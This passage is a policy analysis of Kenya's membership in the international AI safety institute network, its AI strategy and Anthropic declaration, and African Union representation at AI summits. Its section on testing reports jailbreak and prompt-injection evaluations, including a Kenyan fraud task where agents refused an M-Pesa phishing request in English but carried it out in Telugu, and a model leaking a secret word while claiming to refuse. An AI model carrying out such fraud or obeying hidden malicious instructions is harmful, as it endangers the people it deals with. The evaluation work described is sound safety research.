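The Kenyan government launched its national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 on 27 March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting. Opoku listed its three pillars as digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance, skills, investment and ethics are meant to support all three. Moses Thiga, who directs information technology at Kenya's Egerton University, wrote that the main aim was to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of locally built systems. In *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (2026), Thiga also mentioned a proposed AI Task Force that would help oversee the strategy but had no timetable yet. Neither Opoku nor Thiga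 mentioned a plan for a public body to test advanced models.

Kenya has no dedicated AI law, according to Thiga. The Data Protection Act of 2019 comes closest, since it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A 2018 cybercrime law can cover some misuse of AI. The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 met strong opposition from people working in technology and never became law.

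A national AI policy is further along. Emmanuel Kata of the government's ICT Security Directorate said in September 2026 that the draft had reached the validation stage. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reported that public consultation would begin once the responsible principal secretary and cabinet secretary had approved the draft.

Kenya does not appear to have opened or announced a safety institute by December 2026. The most informative source is Liz Orembo, a researcher on the technical committee developing the AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published in July 2026, twenty months after the network's launch, Orembo (2026) credited the government with "encouraging first steps": joining the network and setting up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme under which the Communications Authority supervises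 new AI applications. But she wrote that these steps still required the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, contribute benchmarks and test independently. She had no obvious reason to understate what Kenya could do.

Money is part of the difficulty. Thiga found that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. A testing body funded the same way could still do useful work, but it would depend on its donors' priorities, and possibly on companies whose models it was supposed to test.

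### Technology diplomacy and the Anthropic declaration

Kenya also pursues what its officials call "TechPlomacy" outside the network. In July 2025 Musalia Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary, launched a platform for it, saying of the global conversation on technology that "we're helping shape it" (Lusige, 2025, *Kenya unveils TechPlomacy Connective to lead global AI governance*). At the New Delhi summit the following February, Kenya joined India and Italy in a partnership to spread voice-based AI services in local languages (The Economic Times, 2026, *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa*). In September 2026 it signed a five-year agreement on AI and data with the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, beginning with El Niño monitoring (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*).

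Kenya's clearest success came at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in December 2025, where it led member states to adopt the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability. The resolution was weaker than Kenya had wanted. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* reported that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced the removal of references to AI's use of water and energy. An envoy's office is well suited to proposing a text, finding supporters and deciding what to give up, but those skills are less useful in a network whose members mostly discuss how to run tests.

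The declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is more relevant to testing. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, signed it for Kenya in New York on 22 September 2026, with Thigo as a witness. The agreement covers skills, research, public services, education and health, as well as "AI safety and evaluation", according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). It lets ministries and agencies develop their own programmes with the company. Kenyan law will govern any use of government data, and the Prime Cabinet Secretary's office and the foreign ministry will guide the cooperation.

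Elizabeth Kelly, who signed the declaration for Anthropic, had been director of the US AI Safety Institute in the autumn of 2024, when it prepared to chair the network's first meeting. Kenya's membership may have helped bring about the declaration, but it could also have come about in other ways. *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) reported that Thigo had met Anthropic's leaders in Silicon Valley in July. The signing also came days after Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats, according to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026).

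Rwanda, unlike Kenya, is not in the network, but it had already signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic on health, education and government services, according to the Rwandan Ministry of ICT's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. An African government evidently does not need to belong to the network to reach an agreement with a frontier company.

The Rwandan agreement drew a criticism that could apply to Kenya's. In Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?*, Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance said the announcement was about "adoption, really, rather than building local capacity". Thigo likewise warned Africa against AI systems that create dependency instead of capacity, at a New Delhi summit roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). Kenya's declaration does at least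 include evaluation, and it recognises that Africa needs the capacity to evaluate advanced systems. But Anthropic makes some of the models that Kenya would want to test, so its help could train Kenyan evaluators without providing the independent testing that Orembo called for.

### Is Kenya a member in the same sense as the United Kingdom or Japan?

On paper, Kenya is an equal member of the network. The mission statement, which all ten members agreed to, has only one class of member. CSIS found no voting rules in the founding documents and described the default as consensus, or participation by those who opt in. In principle, Kenya could delay a joint position as easily as Japan could.

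Members differ greatly in what they can contribute. CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year in 2024, and a typical member's at around $10 million. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts. Kenya's envoy had no comparable budget or team.

The decisive difference between Kenya and members such as Australia and France was whom they could send, rather than whether they had an institute. Australia had none in 2024, but its national science agency was spending about $1.4 million a year on research into the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images, according to NIST's fact sheet. France had its evaluation programme. Both could send people whose job was to study or test AI systems. Kenya's delegate was a diplomat with long experience of technology policy, and he had no testing organisation to report back to.

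This affects what a member gets from the network as well as what it contributes. The signatories of the Seoul statement based their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and a government with no test results to exchange will find it hard to reciprocate. Adan and colleagues also thought that methods for evaluating national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. If members follow that advice, Kenya could belong to the network for years and see little of the network's most sensitive work.

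Adan and colleagues proposed making such differences explicit. Countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body would be core members with full voting rights. Countries whose government work on AI safety was still "nascent" would be associates, who could join working groups and use some shared resources but could not vote. Kenya would almost certainly have started as an associate. CSIS suggested that members' influence should match their contributions, and that the network might require newcomers to show a minimum level of expertise. Kenya would have struggled to meet such a requirement in 2024, so it benefited from joining before one existed.

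There is a strong case that Kenya's seat is mainly diplomatic. Its holder is an envoy, his office works chiefly through meetings and partnerships, and Kenya's entry probably owed more to its relationship with the United States than to any technical work. Two years after joining, Kenya still has no public testing body. This need not be a criticism, since even without a laboratory a diplomat can tell the other members that a test ignores African languages, or get Kenyan researchers invited to a meeting.

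Opoku argued that countries define the norms for AI in bodies like the network, and that African governments should seek membership instead of waiting for an invitation. On this view, Kenya was right to join before it had an institute, because a country that waited until it had one would find the methods already settled. He also credited Kenya with laying a domestic foundation for its international role.

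The dates give Opoku's argument only limited support. Ruto created the envoy's post in March 2024 and consultations on the AI strategy began that April, before the network existed, so membership cannot have prompted either. The later steps, such as the draft policy and the safety prize, fit his view better, but Kenya might have taken them anyway. Rwanda, which has never joined the network, had a national AI policy before the first summit.

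Kenya's seat has so far been mainly diplomatic, and it has probably helped the country learn more than it would have outside the network. But Kenya was admitted without a technical body and had no deadline for creating one. Under the tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed, the prospect of a vote would have given the government a reason to fund a testing team. Under the existing arrangement, Kenya has to decide for itself that it wants one, perhaps after its people have worked with other members' evaluators in the network's joint exercises.

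## Contribution: African work in model testing and the international safety report

Kenya's participation is documented in two of the network's three published testing exercises. Its team scored AI answers in Swahili, wrote up those results and, for a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, designed ten new tasks about fraud. Neither exercise's report describes the team running a model itself. African researchers have also tested models outside the network, and three African governments have nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report.

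### How a joint testing exercise runs

The best example is the exercise of early 2025 on whether models stay safe in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as lead authors. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, described the work in detail:

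1. **Choosing models.** The teams tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download and run. They published the results under the labels Model A and Model B, without revealing which was which. A third model acted as judge.
2. **Choosing prompts.** They took 699 English prompts from public test sets. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
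3. **Translating.** They produced more than 6,000 new prompts in nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them.
4. **Running the tests.** Singapore put the prompts to both models on its own software, Moonshot, and sent the answers to the other teams. Japan and Australia also ran tests of their own.
5. **Scoring.** The judge model labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and recorded whether it was a refusal. People then did the same, following Singapore's guide. Where they disagreed with the judge, the human label counted.
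6. **Comparing.** Each team analysed its own languages, and Singapore looked for patterns across all of them.

Translation takes local knowledge as well as language skills. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer served its purpose, because the poem was out of copyright in Canada. A Kenyan team is well placed to catch similar mistakes in Kiswahili.

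### Kiswahili in the first two exercises

The network tested African languages before any African team had a documented role. In a late 2024 pilot, the American institute tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on questions in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the model did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The pilot tested ability rather than safety, and the worked examples given to the model were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The network mentioned "input" from other members but did not say whether Kenya provided any.

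The pilot also showed why it is important to be careful with small differences in scores. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, but their scores differed by more than five points because their software read the answers and limited answer length differently.

In the multilingual exercise, people judged 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of Model B's. Every language, including Kiswahili, stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The choice of model could make a larger difference. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. Jailbreaking was a particular weakness, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili. The same was true in Japanese and Korean, so the problem was not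 confined to languages with little training data.

The Kenyan team's examples illustrate some of these failures. One model gave part of the instructions for something illegal before adding that it was illegal. In another answer, a model revealed a secret word while saying it would not. Some answers were in English, and others just repeated the question. A tester who could not read Kiswahili would have missed much of this.

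### Ten Kenyan fraud tasks

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send an email or transfer money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents, using simulated tools, handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools they required. One task is to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan mobile operator, and get a customer to change the PIN of an M-Pesa mobile money account through a fake link. The other teams used the Kenyan tasks too. The Hindi translators replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money. The Canadian team found that both agents refused the M-Pesa task in English but carried it out in Telugu, a southern Indian language that the Kenyan team was not testing.

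An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in something it read, or handled a harmless but risky request safely. The Kiswahili figures below come from the Kenyan team. The English figures for each type of task come from the Japanese team, and the English totals are ranges because the teams' figures differ slightly.

| Type of task | Tasks | Larger model, English | Larger model, Kiswahili | Smaller model, English | Smaller model, Kiswahili |
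|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious request | 93 | 49% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request, hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 66% | 79% | 8% | 32% |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 68% | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 56–60% | 51% | 24–26% | 20% |

On openly malicious requests, the larger model was 16 points less safe in Kiswahili than in English, and the smaller one 20 points. The overall gap was only four to nine points because both models did better in Kiswahili when the malicious instruction was hidden. This may not be a sign of greater safety. Seah and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes treated hidden instructions as ordinary text, and an agent with a weaker grasp of Kiswahili might ignore an instruction because it had not understood it.

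All these figures come from a single run, and some of the groups are small. Kiswahili also did not have the worst results. The larger model passed about 40 per cent of tasks in Korean, and in Telugu it scored roughly 25 points below its English result.

The judge models were a bigger problem. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the two judges disagreed with Kenyan annotators on about 38 and 42 per cent of the tasks. In the earlier exercise, the judge and the annotators disagreed more than 5 per cent of the time in six languages, and Kiswahili was not one of them. Agents' actions are harder to judge than written answers, which seems to have reduced the judges' reliability more in Kiswahili than in most languages.

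Models can get even simple comparisons of text wrong. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge model that treated the English "they're still learning" as similar to the Swahili "ni utoto tu", meaning "it is just childishness". A native-speaking annotator disagreed because the Swahili phrase is harsher. The two agreed in 95 per cent of cases, so the judge was useful but could not replace the annotator.

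### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports to work out what each member had done in the three exercises. Kenya's role grew:

| Exercise | Led by | Kenya's documented role |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | None |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Scored and analysed Kiswahili answers |
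| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, scored and analysed Kiswahili; helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests |

Apart from the leaders, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks to the exercise on agents. France also ran models, while Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it needs, such as computing power and access to models. Kenya gained some authority over design but, as far as the reports show, none over infrastructure.

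Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", which seems too harsh for the exercise on agents. Kenyan staff chose the frauds, wrote the Kiswahili analysis and were among the report's authors. Canada has no documented model runs in any exercise either, and few people would call its part extractive. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialise, and that a role missing from a report may still have existed. Their concern that Kenya may need another member's help to repeat the tests on a new model is more convincing, because nothing in the reports gives it a right to do so.

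The reports also complicate the picture of Kenya as a member with no technical staff. They attribute the Kiswahili chapters to "Kenya AISI", which Adan and colleagues credit with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but not with dedicated computing power. The same four Kenyans (Angela Kinuthia, Stephanie Kasaon, Michael Michie and Jean Wangari) co-wrote both reports, which supports the idea of a lasting team. But Kenya does not appear to have publicly launched an institute, and the reports use "AISIs" as shorthand for all the participating bodies. "Kenya AISI" is probably a small group of evaluators rather than an institute on the British or Japanese model. Its four members are a modest share of the first report's 46 authors and the second's 70.

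### African testing outside the network

African researchers have had more control over some tests outside the network. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. Masakhane, a continent-wide research community, led three of the others. One of these, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages. For another, Uhura, Masakhane translated English tests of science knowledge and truthfulness into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Masakhane designed Uhura but relied on a company whose models it was testing, since OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

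Sunbird AI in Uganda and a team at South African universities controlled both the design and the resources for their projects. Sunbird studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu with about 20 hours of grant-funded time on advanced chips. The South African team analysed sentiment in tweets, using university computers and paid cloud services. Independent testing can evidently be cheap if the question is narrow.

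Some of the work criticizes other people's tests. The Kenyan group Qhala argued that OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical test for AI models, neglected tropical diseases and relied on Western clinical assumptions. Qhala proposed an alternative but did not run it.

Most of these projects measure how well models work in African languages or settings, rather than whether they could cause severe harm. None of the teams documented access to a company's model before its release, so their findings could not have affected the decision to release it. As far as its published reports show, the network has not given Kenya such access either, but it did bring the Kenyan fraud tasks to the attention of other governments' testers.

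### From safety to measurement

The members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, and confirmed the network's new name and its focus on the science of measurement. The UK government said its task as coordinator was to help shape rigorous methods, and it was to lead the writing of best-practice guidance in 2026.

American priorities had changed too. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that the members' early consensus reflected much of the center's own work.

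*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), covers only existing tests that are scored automatically, often by another model. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, testing safeguards or evaluating agents. Almost all of Kenya's known work for the network falls into these excluded categories. Members had agreed in February that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, but the guidance has no section on this.

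Kenya appears in the document only in the list of the network's ten members. It may still have contributed, since the document does not credit any member with particular passages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) states that Australia contributed through its own safety institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds the European Union, but not Kenya, to the members that wrote related posts on testing. The guidance itself builds on an American draft standard and recommends British and Singaporean testing software, but nothing in it can be similarly traced to Kenya.

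The narrower focus has some advantages for a member with little testing capacity. Running existing tests costs less than building new ones, and NAAIMES expects automated evaluations to be among the first that new evaluators attempt. It recommends small trial runs before expensive full ones. The French institute's published advice for evaluators with limited resources, as summarised by AISI, is to identify the decision the test will inform and then start with a light version. A Kenyan team could follow both recommendations with a model it had downloaded.

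The guidance also requires evaluators to check an automatic judge against human scores on a representative sample. In Kiswahili, that check needs people like the four Kenyan annotators. Other members may want Kenya only for this work and leave its experience of designing tests unused. The next guidance should show whether they do, because the members plan to pay particular attention to agents, the area in which Kenya has contributed most.

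### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. The Bletchley Park summit commissioned the report, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each had a nominee on the expert advisory panel for both editions. These were the three African governments at Bletchley Park, so the summit's guest list seems to have had a lasting effect on the report. Thirty countries nominated experts for the 2025 edition, so the African share was 10 per cent, about the same as at the summit. The European Union, the OECD and the United Nations also had nominees, but the African Union did not.

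Few of the report's other contributors worked at African institutions. Of the about one hundred people credited in the 2025 edition, at least four worked in Africa: the three nominees and Olubayo Adekanmbi of Data Science Nigeria, a senior adviser. The 2026 edition had at least three, including the nominees. These counts go by employer, so they leave out some people with relevant expertise. Chinasa Okolo, who later co-wrote *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, helped write the 2025 edition while at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Jane Munga advised on it from the Carnegie Endowment, also in Washington.

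Government nominees on the panel could comment on the report, but the writers had full discretion over its content. The list of names does not show whether the Kenyan or Rwandan nominees commented, or whether any comment of theirs changed the text. Checking this would require the comments and the successive drafts. There is better evidence that the Kenyan fraud tasks had influence, because other teams translated them, used them and published what they found.

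The report may have had more influence on African policy than African contributors had on the report. The 2026 edition was presented in Kenya that September, while officials were preparing the national AI policy. Kimaiyo covered the two together and noted that the report offers policymakers shared evidence without recommending specific policies. Once the government publishes its draft policy for consultation, readers can check whether it draws on that evidence.

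## Representation: who can speak for Africa, and when the African Union has

The African Union has signed one of the four summits' closing documents, the Paris statement of February 2025. There is no public record of its member states voting on whether to sign it. Two months later, 52 African states signed a declaration on AI in Kigali. African governments can therefore agree on AI, but they have not yet authorised anyone to present a common position to the summits or the network.

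### Representation and presence

A government with a mandate to represent Africa would normally consult other African states before a summit and report to them afterwards. Without that mandate, a Nigerian minister may describe Africa's needs accurately, and Ghanaians may agree, but the minister cannot promise anything on Ghana's behalf.

Journalists often use "representation" more loosely. In *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, Whitehead (2026) reported in July that the eight seats strengthened "the continent's representation". President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs the commission. Eight seats make it more likely that someone will raise African concerns, but a seat alone gives its holder no authority to speak for other African states.

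### The AU's record beside the EU's

| Summit | African Union | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Not among the organisations attending or signing | Attended and signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed neither document | Signed both |
| Paris, February 2025 | AU Commission signed | European Commission signed, with the 27 member states named beside it |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not among the endorsers | Endorsed |

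The AU is absent from the New Delhi list, but probably not for a reason specific to the AU. The United Nations, UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe all signed in Paris, and they are missing too. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists only one organisation besides the EU.

African leaders had a chance to discuss the New Delhi declaration together when the AU Assembly met in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February 2026, four days before participants gathered in New Delhi. AI was on the agenda, since the Assembly named Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed of Ethiopia the AU's "champion" for AI and digital health. There is no sign that the Assembly considered the declaration, and Ethiopia endorsed the text in its own name.

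### Who acted for the AU in Paris, and on what authority?

The African Union's press release *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025) reports that Amani Abou-Zeid, the outgoing commissioner for infrastructure and energy, spoke for the AU in Paris. She called for investment in computing and skills, and for AI that protects Africa's languages and heritage. The press release does not mention the signature. Abou-Zeid probably approved it, because her department was responsible for AI policy, but the French list of signatories names only the Commission.

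The most plausible source of her authority is a recommendation in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), whose preparation she had led. The recommendation gives the AU Commission the job of leading and coordinating Africa's part in international talks and debates, including those about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The Executive Council, which represents all 55 member states, adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024.

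The AU Commission most likely signed the Paris statement for itself, so its signature committed none of the 47 African states that had not signed individually. The Commission's role of leading Africa's participation could be read to include signing the statement, since the text was non-binding and acknowledged the AU's own strategy. A stricter reading is that the member states had approved a role for the Commission but had never seen this text. The French list supports the stricter reading because it names the Commission without its members.

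### How the EU approved its signature

The European Commission obtained its member states' approval before the Paris summit through a written procedure, in which governments vote by correspondence instead of holding a meeting. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the vote opened on 5 February 2025, was extended twice and closed at 19:09 the next evening, four days before the summit. All the delegations agreed that the Commission could endorse the statement "on behalf of the Union".

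Italy voted in favour but attached a statement reserving its decision on joining the platform for public-interest AI, because it had too little information about the platform. EU governments followed this procedure even though the text would not be binding. The procedure took less than two days and let one government record a doubt without stopping the other 26.

To do the same, the AU would need at least four things:

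- **The text in good time.** The host would have to send a draft to Addis Ababa early enough for 55 governments to read it.
- **A body that can approve it between meetings.** The Executive Council has the necessary membership, but its ordinary sessions are months apart. It would have to vote in writing or delegate the decision, perhaps to the member states' ambassadors in Addis Ababa.
- **A rule for disagreement.** Member states would have to decide whether one objection blocks a signature or whether a government can attach a reservation, as Italy did.
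- **A delegate with instructions.** The Commission would need to know what it could accept if the host changed the text at the last minute.

The strategy outlines part of such a system. It proposes a "high-level coordination mechanism" in which the Commission would bring together member states, AU organs and the regional economic communities, such as the East African Community. It also recommends workshops to agree common positions before major global events. If these arrangements exist, they have not yet led to a joint signature at a summit.

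All 27 EU members also signed individually in both Paris and New Delhi, which makes Africa's share of signatures look worse. Among UN members outside both the EU and Africa, 20 per cent signed in Paris (22 of 112), against 13 per cent of African states. In New Delhi the figures were 46 and 22 per cent. Leaving out the EU removes most of the gap between African and other states in Paris and about a third of it in New Delhi. One cohesive bloc can therefore greatly affect such a comparison, though European governments might have signed without coordinating.

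### What the Continental AI Strategy covers

The AU's strategy is mainly about development, but it has a section on safety and security. This section calls for protection against unauthorised access to AI systems and for operators to find and contain any breach quickly. Its description of the threats draws on a British government paper from the run-up to the first summit, at Bletchley Park, although the AU had no delegation there. The threats fall into three groups: digital risks such as fraud and cyberattacks, political risks such as synthetic media, and physical risks to infrastructure and military systems.

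The section also covers how AI could contribute to war. If an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side could raise its readiness and the other could respond, making both more threatening. The AU proposed an expert group on AI and peace, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a centre of excellence in the subject. This is AI safety in the broad sense, and it overlaps somewhat with frontier risk.

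The African Union acknowledged that Africa had "a limited representation and presence" in debates on AI governance. It named a dozen forums for these debates, including the G7, the OECD and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The AI safety summits are not on the list, although two had already happened. The AU also suggested that its members bid to host global AI events, and that it use its G20 seat to form partnerships.

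The AU prepared the strategy quickly. Shilongo and the organisations Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa jointly objected that the Commission had given short notice of online consultations held from 19 to 24 April 2024. The haste weakens the case that the strategy expresses what African publics want, but it does not affect the Commission's mandate, which comes from governments.

The more serious limitation is that the strategy gives the Commission a role but not a detailed position. A commissioner could use it at a summit to defend African languages and data sovereignty, but it would offer little help on the thresholds for severe risk discussed in Seoul.

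### The unfinished common position

The AU usually gives its negotiators a definite position to argue by adopting a Common African Position. The Peace and Security Council, the AU organ responsible for preventing and managing conflicts, made the first request for one on AI on 13 June 2024. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, it asked the Commission to "expeditiously" develop a position on AI and its impact on peace, security, democracy and development. The council had in mind the UN's Summit of the Future, which was three months away. It also asked for an advisory group and for a separate position on the humanitarian law of AI in armed conflict.

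Progress towards a common position was slow. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Addis Ababa research organisation Amani Africa, traces the later steps. Ministers on the council called for a common position again in March 2025, this time along with an African charter on AI. The Commission set up the advisory group that month. In December 2025 the group met in Nairobi to discuss its plans, including the common position.

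The position was still unfinished on 16 April 2026, twenty-two months after the first request. In *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*, the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to speed up the work and submit the result. It also called for "coordinated positions" in global rule-making and encouraged a network of national AI centres through which Africa could speak with a common voice.

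The AU has reached common positions on other subjects, so a general inability to agree cannot explain the delay over AI. In January 2024 the same council adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Another followed in March 2025 on the review of the UN's peacebuilding work, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco's AU PSC Chairmanship in March*.

Part of the difficulty may be that the AU divides its AI work among several bodies, so a summit host who wanted its view on frontier AI could reasonably be unsure which office to ask. The infrastructure and energy department led the strategy, while the political affairs department works with the advisory group. The Assembly has named its own champion for AI and decided to hold an annual AI for Africa Conference. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) warned that so many initiatives risked fragmenting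 the AU's policy and called for a single framework across its institutions.

### The Kigali declaration

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is the best evidence that African states can act together on AI. Its signatories announced it on 4 April 2025 at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, less than eight weeks after seven African states signed the summit statement in Paris.

Published counts of the signatories differ. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* gives 49 of the AU's 55 member states, plus the AU secretariat and Smart Africa. The Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names 52 states and the same two organisations, for a total of 54. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) also reported 54 signatories, and CIL (2025), a newsletter from the National University of Singapore,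 gives the same breakdown. The figure of 52 states is better because anyone can check it against the names. The Brookings count may reflect an earlier list.

Of the 54 African members of the UN, only the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are missing. Congo's absence is not surprising, because its government was accusing Rwanda, the host, of supporting rebels in eastern Congo at the time. Tanzania's absence is harder to explain, and it endorsed the New Delhi declaration ten months later.

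The signatories agreed on a good deal:

- They announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to draw on public, private and philanthropic money.
- They promised shared computing infrastructure in every region of the continent, and access to it for universities and start-ups.
- They adopted an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI.
- They endorsed an African scientific panel to study the risks, opportunities and economic effects of AI.
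- They agreed to align national policies with the AU's strategy.

The preamble also refers to the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Most of the 52 states had signed nothing at any of those summits but were willing to build on the results. Their text calls for safeguards against harm without mentioning weapons or loss of control.

The AU signed the declaration but did not organise the summit. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and its ICT ministry hosted it with the World Economic Forum, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). The centre, Smart Africa and the Kenyan group Qhala facilitated the declaration, and The Star reported support from the Gates Foundation. Joint action needed a willing African host and organisations that could draft a text and collect signatures, but evidently not AU leadership.

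Agreement was easier in Kigali than at the AI safety summits because the signatories mostly agreed on investment and skills, which few governments oppose, and had no outside powers to bargain with. The ministers and officials who signed described themselves as "duly authorized", but each was authorized by only one government. They did not appoint a delegation for later summits. At New Delhi, eleven of the 52 endorsed the closing document, signing separately, and the other 41 did not endorse it.

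### Two African councils on AI

The Africa AI Council could in theory become a common voice for Africa. The Kigali signatories endorsed it and placed it under a Smart Africa steering committee that the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union co-chair. Smart Africa also endorsed the council later that year, and its chief executive, Lacina Koné, called the decision "a defining moment for the continent's digital future" (CIO Africa, *Smart Africa endorses Africa AI Council*, 2025).

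Smart Africa's board formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025. Kagame chairs the board, which includes 42 African heads of state and the AU's energy and infrastructure commissioner. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union chose the council's members from more than 400 applications. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a copy of the press release, lists seven ministers (from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe) and eight independent members.

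This gives the council considerable political backing, but its mandate is to make recommendations, and it cannot sign for the states that endorsed it. Its membership would also be awkward in talks about frontier companies, because employees of Google and Microsoft hold two of the independent seats. They may give useful advice on attracting investment, but the council would have an obvious conflict of interest on how strictly governments should test Google's models.

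Before the council existed, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed a partial solution to this problem. They wanted the council to convene a working group of African safety experts, independent enough to work with outsiders, that would develop a regional position and represent the council in international forums. The group could be set up quickly because it could start with experts already working in Africa. The council, and ultimately the governments behind it, would still have to decide how much authority the group had to act on their behalf.

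The Africa Public Interest AI Council is a different body with a similar name. *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* (Njaaga) described it as a new council that would advise governments on issues including local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy. *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October that it would examine how AI policies affect public participation, ahead of Kenya's 2027 election. It seems to be connected to a group called the Samawati Collective, but there is no public record of a government or AU organ giving it authority. It can therefore criticise governments more freely, but it cannot negotiate for them.

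### Does Kenya speak for Africa in the network?

Kenya's officials are the only Africans in the network who speak for a government. They also raise concerns that other African countries share. At the New Delhi roundtable summarised by Digital Watch, Kenya's envoy, Thigo, objected to systems that extract African data while the value goes elsewhere. Kenya's tests in Kiswahili could help people in Tanzania and Uganda as much as Kenyans. Kenya would represent Africa if that meant only raising African interests.

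Kenya's seat in the network does not amount to a mandate to speak for Africa. The members' mission statement lists Kenya as a country, with no reference to a region. The AU's Peace and Security Council did not mention the network or Kenya's seat in its decisions of June 2024 and April 2026. AU member states gave the AU Commission the job of coordinating Africa's part in global debates. Kenya is not known to consult other African governments before network meetings or to report back to them, and they have no agreed way to correct it if it misjudges their interests.

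Shared interests are also a poor guide to what other governments would want. A government that hopes to attract an American data centre may be less keen on strict testing than one worried about fraud in its mobile money system. Kenya also has its own agreement with Anthropic to consider. A Ghanaian or Moroccan official would therefore have good reason not to treat Kenya's views as their own, though this doesn't make Kenya a bad advocate.

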